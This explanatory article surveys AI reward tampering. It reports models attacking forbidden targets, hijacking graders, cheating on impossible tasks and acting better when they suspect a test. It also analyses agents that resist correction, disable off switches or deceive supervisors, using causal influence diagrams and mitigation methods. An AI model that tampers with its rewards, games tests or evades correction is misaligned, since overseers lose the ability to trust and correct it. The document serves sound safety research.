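Some of Astra's improvement may come from behaving better when it suspects a test. It mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. With those tasks left out, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only the tasks where the models wrote down their suspicions. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's.

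The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

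Instructions therefore seem to have more effect on some newer models than they had on o3. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives another example. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 percent of the time without an instruction against it and 20 percent with one. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction reduced its rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent. On the same tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

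The clearest recent case of tampering comes from a model that Anthropic trained for the purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model by reinforcement learning on 80 real production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider the result a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

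The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, would tamper with its own reward function. In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it also tried to hijack the grader. It attacked outside companies in the simulations even after describing them as real, whereas the version before this training never made an unauthorized attack. Its written reasoning strongly emphasized satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

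Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. They also report that it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything is wrong with the model. A model that rarely misbehaves on such tests may therefore still be willing to tamper with its reward.

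### Do these rates measure an incentive?

A model may tamper with its reward because tampering was rewarded in training, because it is imitating examples, or because it has misunderstood its situation. The tampering can look the same in each case.

Training a model to imitate some exploits can make it use others it has not seen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on examples of some exploits and testing them on others, using coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models then used the unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not they were prompted to. Qwen models did so to a significant degree only when prompted. Training on the same examples can therefore lead different models to use exploits at quite different rates, even if an exploit would earn them the same reward.

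Models are also often confused about their environment. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers to a programming contest that it assumed were within reach but did not exist. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking, because the habit may have come from successful cheating in training. The newsletter EHO Musings describes something similar in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents tried to satisfy a check that they wrongly assumed the grader would make.

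Training can also reward a misunderstanding of the task. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, the agent should reach a goal without falling into water. Smaller Qwen models mistook the water for the goal. Falling in ended the episode, so they lost fewer points than they would have by wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. A model's behavior can therefore increase its reward even when the model doesn't understand why.

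A tampering rate doesn't show whether tampering gets more reward on average than honest attempts do. Suppose a model tampers in 1 percent of its attempts at a task, and half of those tampering attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other half get nothing. The average reward for tampering is then 0.5. Training will tend to make tampering more common if honest attempts average 0.2, and rarer if they average 0.8.

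Harder tasks lower the average reward for honest work, which makes tampering relatively more attractive even if it succeeds no more often. This fits a benchmark result in Rogero's survey, in which models that didn't reward hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. It would also help explain why o3 cheated so much more on RE-Bench. But a model that is stuck may also be more easily confused about what its task allows, which could produce the same pattern.

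Penalties also change which behavior earns more. If a monitor catches 70 percent of the successful tampering in the example and cancels the reward, tampering earns 0.15 on average, less than the 0.2 for honest work. The model could then earn more by working honestly or by tampering in ways the monitor misses. METR warned in 2025 that punishing detected cheating might teach models to hide it, and recommended repairing the scoring function instead. A tampering rate of zero is therefore ambiguous. Astra may have left the second copy of the answer alone because getting a high score by such means is no longer its objective, or because it learned in training that such attacks get punished.

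The comparison between Hacker-Opus and its starting point gives the best evidence that reward matters, because the unauthorized attacks appeared only after training in which cheating could earn reward. Højmark and colleagues' work on contrastive belief updates also suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what its grader rewards. Neither result measures how much more reward a model expects from tampering than from honest work. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the reward for tampering while keeping the task, instructions and examples the same, and see whether the rate of tampering changes with it.

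## How does a causal diagram show whether tampering pays?

Designers can learn from the way a system is built whether an agent could gain by tampering, even though tampering rates don't show whether it does. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of what an agent decides, what its decisions can affect, and what it is trying to maximize. Designers can rule out some incentives from the shape of this graph, without knowing any probabilities or how the agent works inside.

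Influence diagrams began as a tool for helping people make decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a system trained to maximize an objective would have reason to do. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the problems researchers have since modeled with them.

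### Nodes and arrows

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much a person should eat to be as fit as possible. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the system can't observe directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

The diagram for this system has three kinds of node. A *decision node*, usually a square, represents something the agent chooses, which here is the recommended calorie intake. A *utility node*, often a diamond, represents a number the agent tries to maximize, such as the person's fitness in this system. The remaining nodes, the person's physical activity and the step count, are *chance nodes*, drawn as circles. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximizes their expected sum.

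An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. Physical activity has arrows to the step count and fitness, and calorie intake has an arrow to fitness. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The only information link here runs from the step count to calorie intake, so the recommendation can depend on the step count but not directly on physical activity. The arrows never form a loop.

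Causal arrows describe what would happen if someone changed one thing from outside. Exercising more would raise the step count, but shaking the tracker would not make the person more active, so the arrow runs only from activity to steps. An arrow means that a direct effect is possible, not certain, and a missing arrow means that there is none.

### Following the paths

An instrumental goal is something the agent can cause and that in turn raises what it is optimizing. In a diagram, both steps have to follow the arrows. This gives a simple test:

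Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path runs from a decision, through X, to a utility node.

If no path leads from a decision to X, then X stays the same whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the agent's utility. In both cases, the agent can't gain anything through X.

An earlier version of the test required only a path from X to a utility node. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that by that test a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. The earlier version still helps find weak points, because it identifies what an agent would benefit from controlling if it ever found a way.

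*Agent Incentives* also defines the incentive in terms of expected utility. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had after some other decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, some d makes

expected U(X_d) ≠ expected U

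For example, suppose a recommendation system chooses posts to maximize clicks. A political post agitates the user, who then clicks with probability 0.6. An apolitical post leaves the user calm, and the probability of a click is 0.3. The system therefore chooses the political post. If the user saw this post but stayed calm, the probability of a click would be only 0.2. Agitating the user thus raises the probability by 0.4, so the system has an incentive to influence the user's mood.

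The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path would then run from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the incentive to change those opinions would disappear, whatever the probabilities were. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions, without including the effect of earlier posts.

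### What a path doesn't prove

A diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* proves that whenever a diagram with one decision contains such a path, some choice of probabilities creates the incentive, though others may not. For instance, if the scoring program already gives the maximum reward in every state, an agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path is still there.

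The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the test to AI systems that learn from human feedback. One proposed safeguard gives the human a second AI system that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. This may make the human much harder to fool, but a path still runs from the first system's behavior, through the human's preferences, to the feedback, so the test gives the same result with or without the second system.

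An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do so by accident. For example, a cleaning robot could unplug the computer that runs its scoring program while vacuuming. The analysis also assumes that the agent chooses the best available policy, so an agent that doesn't may fail to act on an incentive it has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between this kind of incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would benefit from, and intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The diagram is therefore not direct evidence about why o3 or any other trained model tampered.

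### Influence that only provides information

If every path from X to utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else.

Suppose the calorie system can update the tracker's software before making its recommendation. The person is equally likely to be active or inactive, and the right recommendation has utility 1 and the wrong one 0. If the tracker identifies the person's activity level correctly 80 percent of the time, the expected utility is 0.8. An update that makes the tracker perfectly accurate raises this to 1. But if the system made the tracker show 10,000 steps every day, the system would have to guess the person's activity level, and its expected utility would fall to 0.5.

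The step count affects fitness only through the recommendation, so the system gains nothing from a high count in itself. If the system were rewarded directly for the step count, the diagram would have a path from the step count to utility that bypassed the recommendation, and the system could gain by faking 10,000 steps.

### Where the arrows come from

The test is only as reliable as the diagram, and data alone may not show how to draw it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues illustrate this in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) with rain, a sprinkler and slippery pavement. A graph with arrows from slipperiness to rain can fit the same observations as one with the arrows reversed, although making the pavement slippery would not cause rain.

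Experiments can do better. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a procedure that holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. The paper proves that an algorithm based on this procedure recovers the correct graph if the experimenters can intervene on every part of the system.

For a reward process, those experiments would have to include acts of tampering. If the designers test only ordinary cleaning actions, the scoring program never changes, and they may wrongly leave out the arrow from the robot's actions to the program. They cannot use a record without tampering to discover that tampering is possible, or to distinguish the intended objective from the tampering-extended one.

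*Agent Incentives* points out that many arrows follow directly from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This helps with the parts they specified, but less with software bugs or side channels they don't know about.

The result can also depend on which node counts as the decision. Ward and colleagues consider a tool that interprets a neural network's internal workings to help a human give feedback. If only the network's outward behavior counts as the decision, no path runs from the decision through the tool's interpretation, so the diagram shows no incentive to fool the tool. If the internal workings count as the decision, such a path exists. Ward and colleagues argue for the second diagram because training with different feedback would change the internal workings but not how they produce behavior.

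### A reward function that can change

In the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, arrows run from each state S_t and action A_t to the next state, and from each state to its reward, which is a utility node. Here the reward function is assumed to be fixed, so no arrow leads to it from an action, and tampering with it is impossible.

Everitt and Hutter drop this assumption by adding chance nodes for the intended reward function Θ\* and the reward function Θ_t implemented at each time t. The main arrows for the cleaning robot are:

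| Arrow | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ | Picking up a cup changes the office |
| S₂ → R₂ | The mess in the office affects the reward |
| Θ₂ → R₂ | The scoring program determines what each mess costs |
| Θ₁ → Θ₂ | The program stays the same unless something changes it |
| Θ\* → Θ₂ | Engineers correct the program to match what they want |
| A₁ → Θ₂ | The robot can edit the program or prevent a correction |

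The robot's first action can now affect its next reward in two ways:

wanted path: A₁ → S₂ → R₂

tampering path: A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

An action can affect later rewards through the state or through the scoring program. A cup picked up now may still be off the floor at time 3 (A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃), and an edited program may still be running then (A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃). Since Θ₂ lies on a path from an action to a reward, changing the scoring program may be an instrumental goal. The theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers a single decision, but it applies here if we treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

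No arrow leads into Θ\*, which represents the designers' intentions, and Θ\* affects the observed reward only through the implemented reward function. A robot that maximizes observed reward therefore has no reason to follow those intentions except to the extent that the implemented reward function reflects them.

The path through Θ₂ can represent either tampering or legitimate influence. A robot that calls an engineer to fix a faulty program also changes Θ₂. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the two by specifying conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one, such as the robot not editing the code. Influence counts as tampering if it breaks those conditions, but the arrows don't show whether it does.

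Input tampering has a similar path. Let O₂ be what the camera shows and let Θᴼ₂ be the relation between the office and the camera image, which the robot changes by gluing a photograph over the lens. The path is then

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

If the robot navigates with the same camera, the diagram also has a path from O₂ through the robot's next action to later rewards. The photograph would stop the robot from seeing where it is going, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera.

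### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate reward function tampering with a small gridworld that contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them. Its observed reward at each step is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The implemented reward function has two parameters, d and r, each either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are d = 1 and r = −1. But the world starts with d = −1 and r = 1, so rocks increase the reward and the diamond reduces it.

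Two tiles in the grid each control one parameter, and the parameter's sign flips when the agent stands on its tile. A user on another tile sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent visits. The designers expect the agent to visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles, so it tampers if it avoids the user or steps on those tiles.

The table shows what the agent receives per step once it has finished moving objects, assuming that the goal area starts empty and the agent can get every object there.

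| Strategy | d | r | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction, gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, gather the rocks | −1 | 1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both parameters to 1, gather everything | 1 | 1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximizes the sum of its observed rewards, does best with the third strategy if it has enough time. If it avoids the user, it only has to flip d, because r is already 1. Its observed reward of 3 is the highest possible in this world. But the designers would have been better off if the agent had done nothing, since an empty goal area has an intended reward of 0. Merely avoiding the user also yields more observed reward than accepting the correction, so the agent has a reason to tamper even if it can't reach the parameter tiles.

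The agent does gain reward along the tampering path. Suppose all three objects are in the goal area, but the parameters have the values they would have had if the agent had never flipped d. The observed reward is then −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 3, so the agent gains 2 points per step through Θ alone. The intended reward is −1 in both cases.

The same diagram also fits a world in which tampering has no advantage over accepting the user's correction. If there were no rocks, an agent that accepted the correction and gathered the diamond would observe a reward of 1 per step, and so would an agent that flipped d itself. The agent would still benefit from a change in its reward function, but the correction would be just as good as tampering if both took equally long. Both worlds have the same arrows, so we need the numbers to tell the worlds apart.

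Whether tampering earns more reward also depends on the time left. Suppose the third strategy takes 10 steps longer than the first, and ignore any reward before the objects are in place. If m steps remain when the honest agent finishes, it earns m, while the tampering agent earns 3 × (m − 10). Tampering therefore earns more only if m is greater than 15.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents in an earlier version of this gridworld. The agent could change the reward function by pushing a word that determined which objects earned reward. At first, diamonds earned reward, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by tampering. It collected more observed reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by its current reward function, but did much worse at gathering diamonds. The experiment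 shows that a standard agent can learn to use the tampering path, but because the word was an ordinary object within easy reach, it doesn't show how readily the agent would find such a path in a larger world.

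## Does judging the future by the current reward function remove the incentive?

An agent gains from rewriting its scoring program only if the rewritten program will score what happens afterwards. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score its plans with the program it has now. The agent then has no reason to change its program to give higher scores. But it may still have a reason to block corrections, and the design doesn't help if the current program already gives high scores for tampering.

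### One change to the sum

At time k, a standard agent looks for actions that maximize the total reward it will observe up to the last step, m:

sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), for t from k + 1 to m

Everitt and Hutter describe *current-reward-function optimization*, which changes one symbol:

sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), for t from k + 1 to m

The agent still predicts the future states S_t, but it scores them all with Θ_k, the reward function it has when it decides. It can't change Θ_k, because its action comes afterwards. At step k+1, the agent scores its plans with whatever reward function it has by then.

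In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the starting reward function gives 1 point for each rock in the goal area and −1 for the diamond, although the designers want the reverse. The table shows the per-step scores of the same three strategies under both rules, once the objects are in place.

| Strategy | In the goal area | Score by the function in force then | Score by the starting function |
|---|---|---|---|
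| Accept the user's correction, gather the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user, gather the rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both parameters to 1, gather everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | 1 |

A standard agent prefers the strategy worth 3. The starting function values that strategy at only 1, because it subtracts a point for the diamond whatever the agent does to the parameter. An agent that judges the future by the starting function therefore gains nothing by rewriting it. But its best strategy is to avoid the user, which the designers also count as tampering. Whether the agent does this depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

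### From Gödel machines to a proof

Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Before each rewrite, it must prove that the change will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. It can even replace its utility function, which defines what it maximizes, but only if the new function is provably better by the old one's standards.

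This protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of rewards that arrive as inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its inputs before it receives them. They argue that a reward-maximizing agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above

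1 / (2 − average reward without the box)

If honest work earns 0.6 a step, the threshold is about 71 percent. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. The agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still feed it false rewards.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) replaces the reward signal with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If the designers are unsure which function is right, the agent can weight several candidates by their probability, but then its actions might influence which candidate it favors.

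Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent of this general kind will not change its utility function. In his model, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow next, and it scores every possible future with the same utility function. The current policy already makes the best available choice at every point. A replacement policy could have a strictly higher value only if it made a better choice at some later point, so no such replacement exists.

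Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard notes that the result agrees with a less formal argument by Steve Omohundro, who predicted in 2008 that AI systems would try to preserve their goals.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this prediction holds. In their model, the agent chooses its next utility function or next policy as part of every action. A real agent would have less freedom to modify itself, but a proof that an agent won't misuse this freedom also covers agents with less of it.

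The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper compares three agents, which differ in how they value this command.

Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, and the original reward function gives good chess 0.5 per step. After the rewrite, the agent would have no reason to play well, and the original function would give its careless moves 0.1 per step.

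| Agent | Judges future steps by | Expects its later moves to follow | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 1.4 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the rewrite, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any plan can be worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that for this agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the maximum is optimal in every situation. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep its high scores.

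The ignorant agent doesn't account for how rewriting its utility function will change the way it plays. It expects good chess whether or not it makes the change, so it values both options equally. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it has no incentive to rewrite its utility function but might do so by accident.

The realistic agent foresees the careless moves it would make after a rewrite and judges them by its current function. It values the rewrite at 1.4, which is 0.5 for the present move plus 0.9 × 1 for the careless play that follows, so it leaves the function alone. By the theorem for this agent, if its first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function.

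Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would make a worse choice after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the switch would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent won't make it. The same reasoning applies to every later policy.

Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code. This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds however the agent chooses between equally good options. Hibbard showed only that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

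The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent could still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened, just as a Gödel machine could use the delusion box.

A realistic agent can also protect itself too well. It will resist its designers' attempts to replace its original utility function, even if that function is wrong. If the designers make it take occasional random actions to keep it learning, it may switch this off, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

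### Time inconsistency

A current-reward-function agent can undo its own work. In the gridworld, it may push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the user's correction to make room for the diamond. Each move makes sense under the reward function the agent has at the time, but the effort is wasted. Everitt and Hutter call this *time inconsistency* and describe two kinds of agent that deal with it differently.

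A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) expects its later actions to serve whatever reward function it has by then. This is the realistic agent under another name. The relevant path in its causal diagram is

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → score of S₃ by Θ₁

The agent's first action can affect its next reward function, which determines its next action and therefore the resulting state. The agent scores that state by its first reward function, so it benefits if its later selves keep that function.

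In the gridworld, a TI-considering agent predicts that if it meets the user, it will then gather the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. If it avoids the user, it will gather two rocks and score 2. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks, a result the designers would score at −2.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its current reward function, even if that function changes. This removes the path through Θ₂, because the agent's plan doesn't account for how a new function would change its actions. At the start, the agent plans to gather rocks and has no reason to walk around the user. When it reaches the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. The agent then replans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond, as the designers intended.

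This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. The TI-ignoring agent neither resists nor seeks correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to make the detour and would keep gathering rocks. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would walk over the tile and flip the parameter.

The 2016 paper treated this kind of ignorance as a flaw, because an agent that doesn't foresee the effects of self-modification may damage itself. Everitt and Hutter treat it as an option. A TI-considering agent is better if the main danger is accidental damage to a good reward function. But designers who aren't sure they have specified the right function have a strong reason to prefer a TI-ignoring agent, because the user needs to be able to change the function.

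### What the claims assume

Everitt and Hutter's conclusions about these agents rest on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the causal diagram.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail | Which agent needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Someone reads the function to decide whether to cooperate with the agent | Both |
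| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world works | The user's reaction to a changed function reveals something useful | TI-considering |
| State-based | The current function scores states of the world, not later reward functions | The current function gives points for an altered scoring program | Both |

If the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for it is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function if it is private and state-based. This second result doesn't require the function to be uninformative, because designers can build the TI-ignoring agent to plan as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

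Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. For example, it is hard to keep a reward function private. If a business partner will work only with agents whose code rewards keeping promises, an agent may gain by rewriting its reward function to win the contract, even when it judges the outcome by its current reward function.

### Which common algorithms ignore changes

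Some standard learning algorithms ignore certain kinds of interference. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action sometimes differs from the one carried out, for instance because a supervisor steps in. It doesn't cover changes to the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter use its analysis to suggest which algorithms might be TI-considering and which TI-ignoring.

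The algorithms differ in what they assume about the next action when they estimate how good the current one is. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

This formula assumes that the agent will be able to carry out the best next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that simple Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state, eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. This requires every action to occur in every state infinitely often.

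They tested four algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3 respectively. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

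The table shows what the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs in this environment, and what they learned in two gridworlds. One has an off switch that the agent can disable, and the other has a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves unreliable.

| Algorithm | Next action it assumes | Simulation and supervisor | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
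| Q-learning | The best one | Tries to exploit in both places, gets −3 | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one its policy would choose | Tries to exploit in both places, gets −3 | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that took place | Chooses the simulation and exploits it, gets 1 | Disables it | Avoids it |
| Evolution strategies | None, since they compare only total rewards | Behaves in simulation, exploits in reality, gets 3 | Disables it | Avoids it |

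Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to deceive the supervisor. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable here because its attempts to exploit the flaw were obvious.

The gridworlds show the same trade-off as the two kinds of current-reward-function agent. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored helpful and harmful interference alike. Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, even though Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is currently following, and Q-learning is not. This counts against earlier researchers' suspicion that the difference between algorithms depends on whether they are on-policy.

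Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. But a TI-ignoring algorithm isn't necessarily a current-reward-function agent. Ordinary Q-learning learns from whatever reward it observes, so if flipping a switch increases later rewards, it can learn to flip the switch.

### If the current objective already rewards tampering

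The state-based assumption matters most for the problem of tampering-extended objectives. It requires the current function to score only the state of the world, such as the mess in an office. A tampering-extended objective also gives points for a changed scoring program, so the score at time t becomes

R(S_t, Θ_t; Θ_k)

Here Θ_k is still the standard the agent judges by, but Θ_t is now one of the things it judges. In the diagram, an arrow now runs from Θ₂ to the score, which restores the tampering path:

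A₁ → Θ₂ → score at time 2 by Θ₁

Suppose the cleaning robot's current reward function subtracts 1 for each mess but gives 10 if the scoring program always returns 10. A clean office is then worth 0 per step, and a rewritten program is worth 10. Tampering therefore scores higher than cleaning even when the robot judges the future by its current reward function.

Both kinds of agent would then tamper, and even the TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to stop engineers from restoring the program, because the current function gives reward only while the program stays rewritten. Current-reward-function optimization protects whatever objective the agent has, but doesn't help it acquire the right one.

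A "state-based" reward function could still reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that for an agent in the wider world, the state might be the state of the entire universe, which would include the computer that runs the scoring program. A function that appears to score only the state of the world could then give points for certain contents of that computer's memory. To satisfy the assumption, the designers have to separate the reward process from the rest of the world and make sure that the current function ignores that process.

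The design can still help if the current function gives only a little weight to tampering. Suppose the function is a fixed weighted average, with 95 percent of the weight on the intended objective and 5 percent on the tampering-extended one. Honest work is worth 0.6 a step under both objectives. Tampering interrupts this work, so it is worth 0 under the intended objective, but it is worth 1 under the extended one.

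The current function then scores a step of tampering at 0.05. The agent may predict that tampering would produce an observed reward of 1 and that this would change its later reward function, but neither prediction raises the score. So the agent has no reason to test whether tampering works, however many steps remain. With the same numbers, the planning agent that learns from its rewards ran the test if at least 29 steps remained.

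This advantage is real but limited. If the agent can tamper without interrupting its work, a 5 percent weight on the objective that also rewards tampering raises the score for tampering from 0.6 to 0.62, which makes it worthwhile. If tampering does interrupt the work, it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 60 percent. Rewards from a record without tampering can't change this weight, so it depends on the agent's prior or on how its reward model generalizes.

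### Checking each experience before learning from it

Most trained agents learn from one reward after another, and their behavior changes gradually. They don't score their plans with an explicit reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts current-reward-function optimization to such agents. Its method treats every new experience as a possible self-modification and tests whether the agent should learn from it.

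The method is an addition to algorithms that store experiences in a memory, called a replay buffer, and learn from samples of it. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model, which predicts the observed reward, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. When a new experience arrives, the method works as follows:

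1. If the observed reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with the original agent's current reward model and value function.
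4. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If it scores worse, the agent discards the experience and the environment restarts.

In most of the gridworlds, each copy trained for 5,000 steps or more, and the method simulated 30 steps of behavior at a time. The method needs this long look ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, it didn't reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behavior changed only after its value function had begun to favor the hack, and by then the reward model also scored the hack favorably.

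In Box Moving, one of the gridworlds, the agent should move a box upward, and it has learned that upward moves earn 1 point and downward moves lose 1. It then finds a cell that gives 5 points but leads it to push the box down. The copy trained on this experience keeps returning to the cell. The current reward model scores that behavior below moving the box up, so the agent discards the experience. In another version, where the agent can collect the 5 points without interfering with the box, the method accepted every experience and the agent learned the best policy.

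### What the guarantee covers

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee about each decision. Suppose the method's score for each copy is within ε of that copy's true return, meaning its discounted total of intended reward. Then

- the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε
- the method never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

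For example, suppose ε is 3 and the copy trained without the new experience has a true return of 50. Its score is then at least 47. If the copy trained with the experience has a true return of 43, its score is at most 46, so the method rejects the experience. If its true return is 45, it could score 48 while the other copy scores 47, and the method might accept a harmful experience.

The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out many small losses adding up. It is also only as good as ε. In the simplest case, with accurate simulations, the error in a score is at most

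[(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] × largest error of the reward model + γⁿ × largest error of the value function

where n is the number of simulated steps. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, as in most of the gridworld experiments, the bound is about 15.7 times the first error plus 0.21 times the second. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.05 and the value function never by more than 1, ε is about 1.

But if the reward model gives a score of 1 to an act of tampering that deserves 0, ε could be about 16. The method would then be certain to reject an experience only if it lowered the return by about 32 or more. Rewards in these gridworlds lie between −1 and 1, so no two policies can differ in return by more than 40. A reward model that already rewards tampering therefore makes the guarantee nearly useless, for the same reason that a tampering-extended objective defeats current-reward-function optimization.

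### Results in seven environments

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs in each. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without the check, and with an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward.

| Environment | Source of unintended reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 points but leads the agent to push the box the wrong way |
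| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the observed reward for each rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | A robot arm earns 50 points by staying in a small region for 15 steps |
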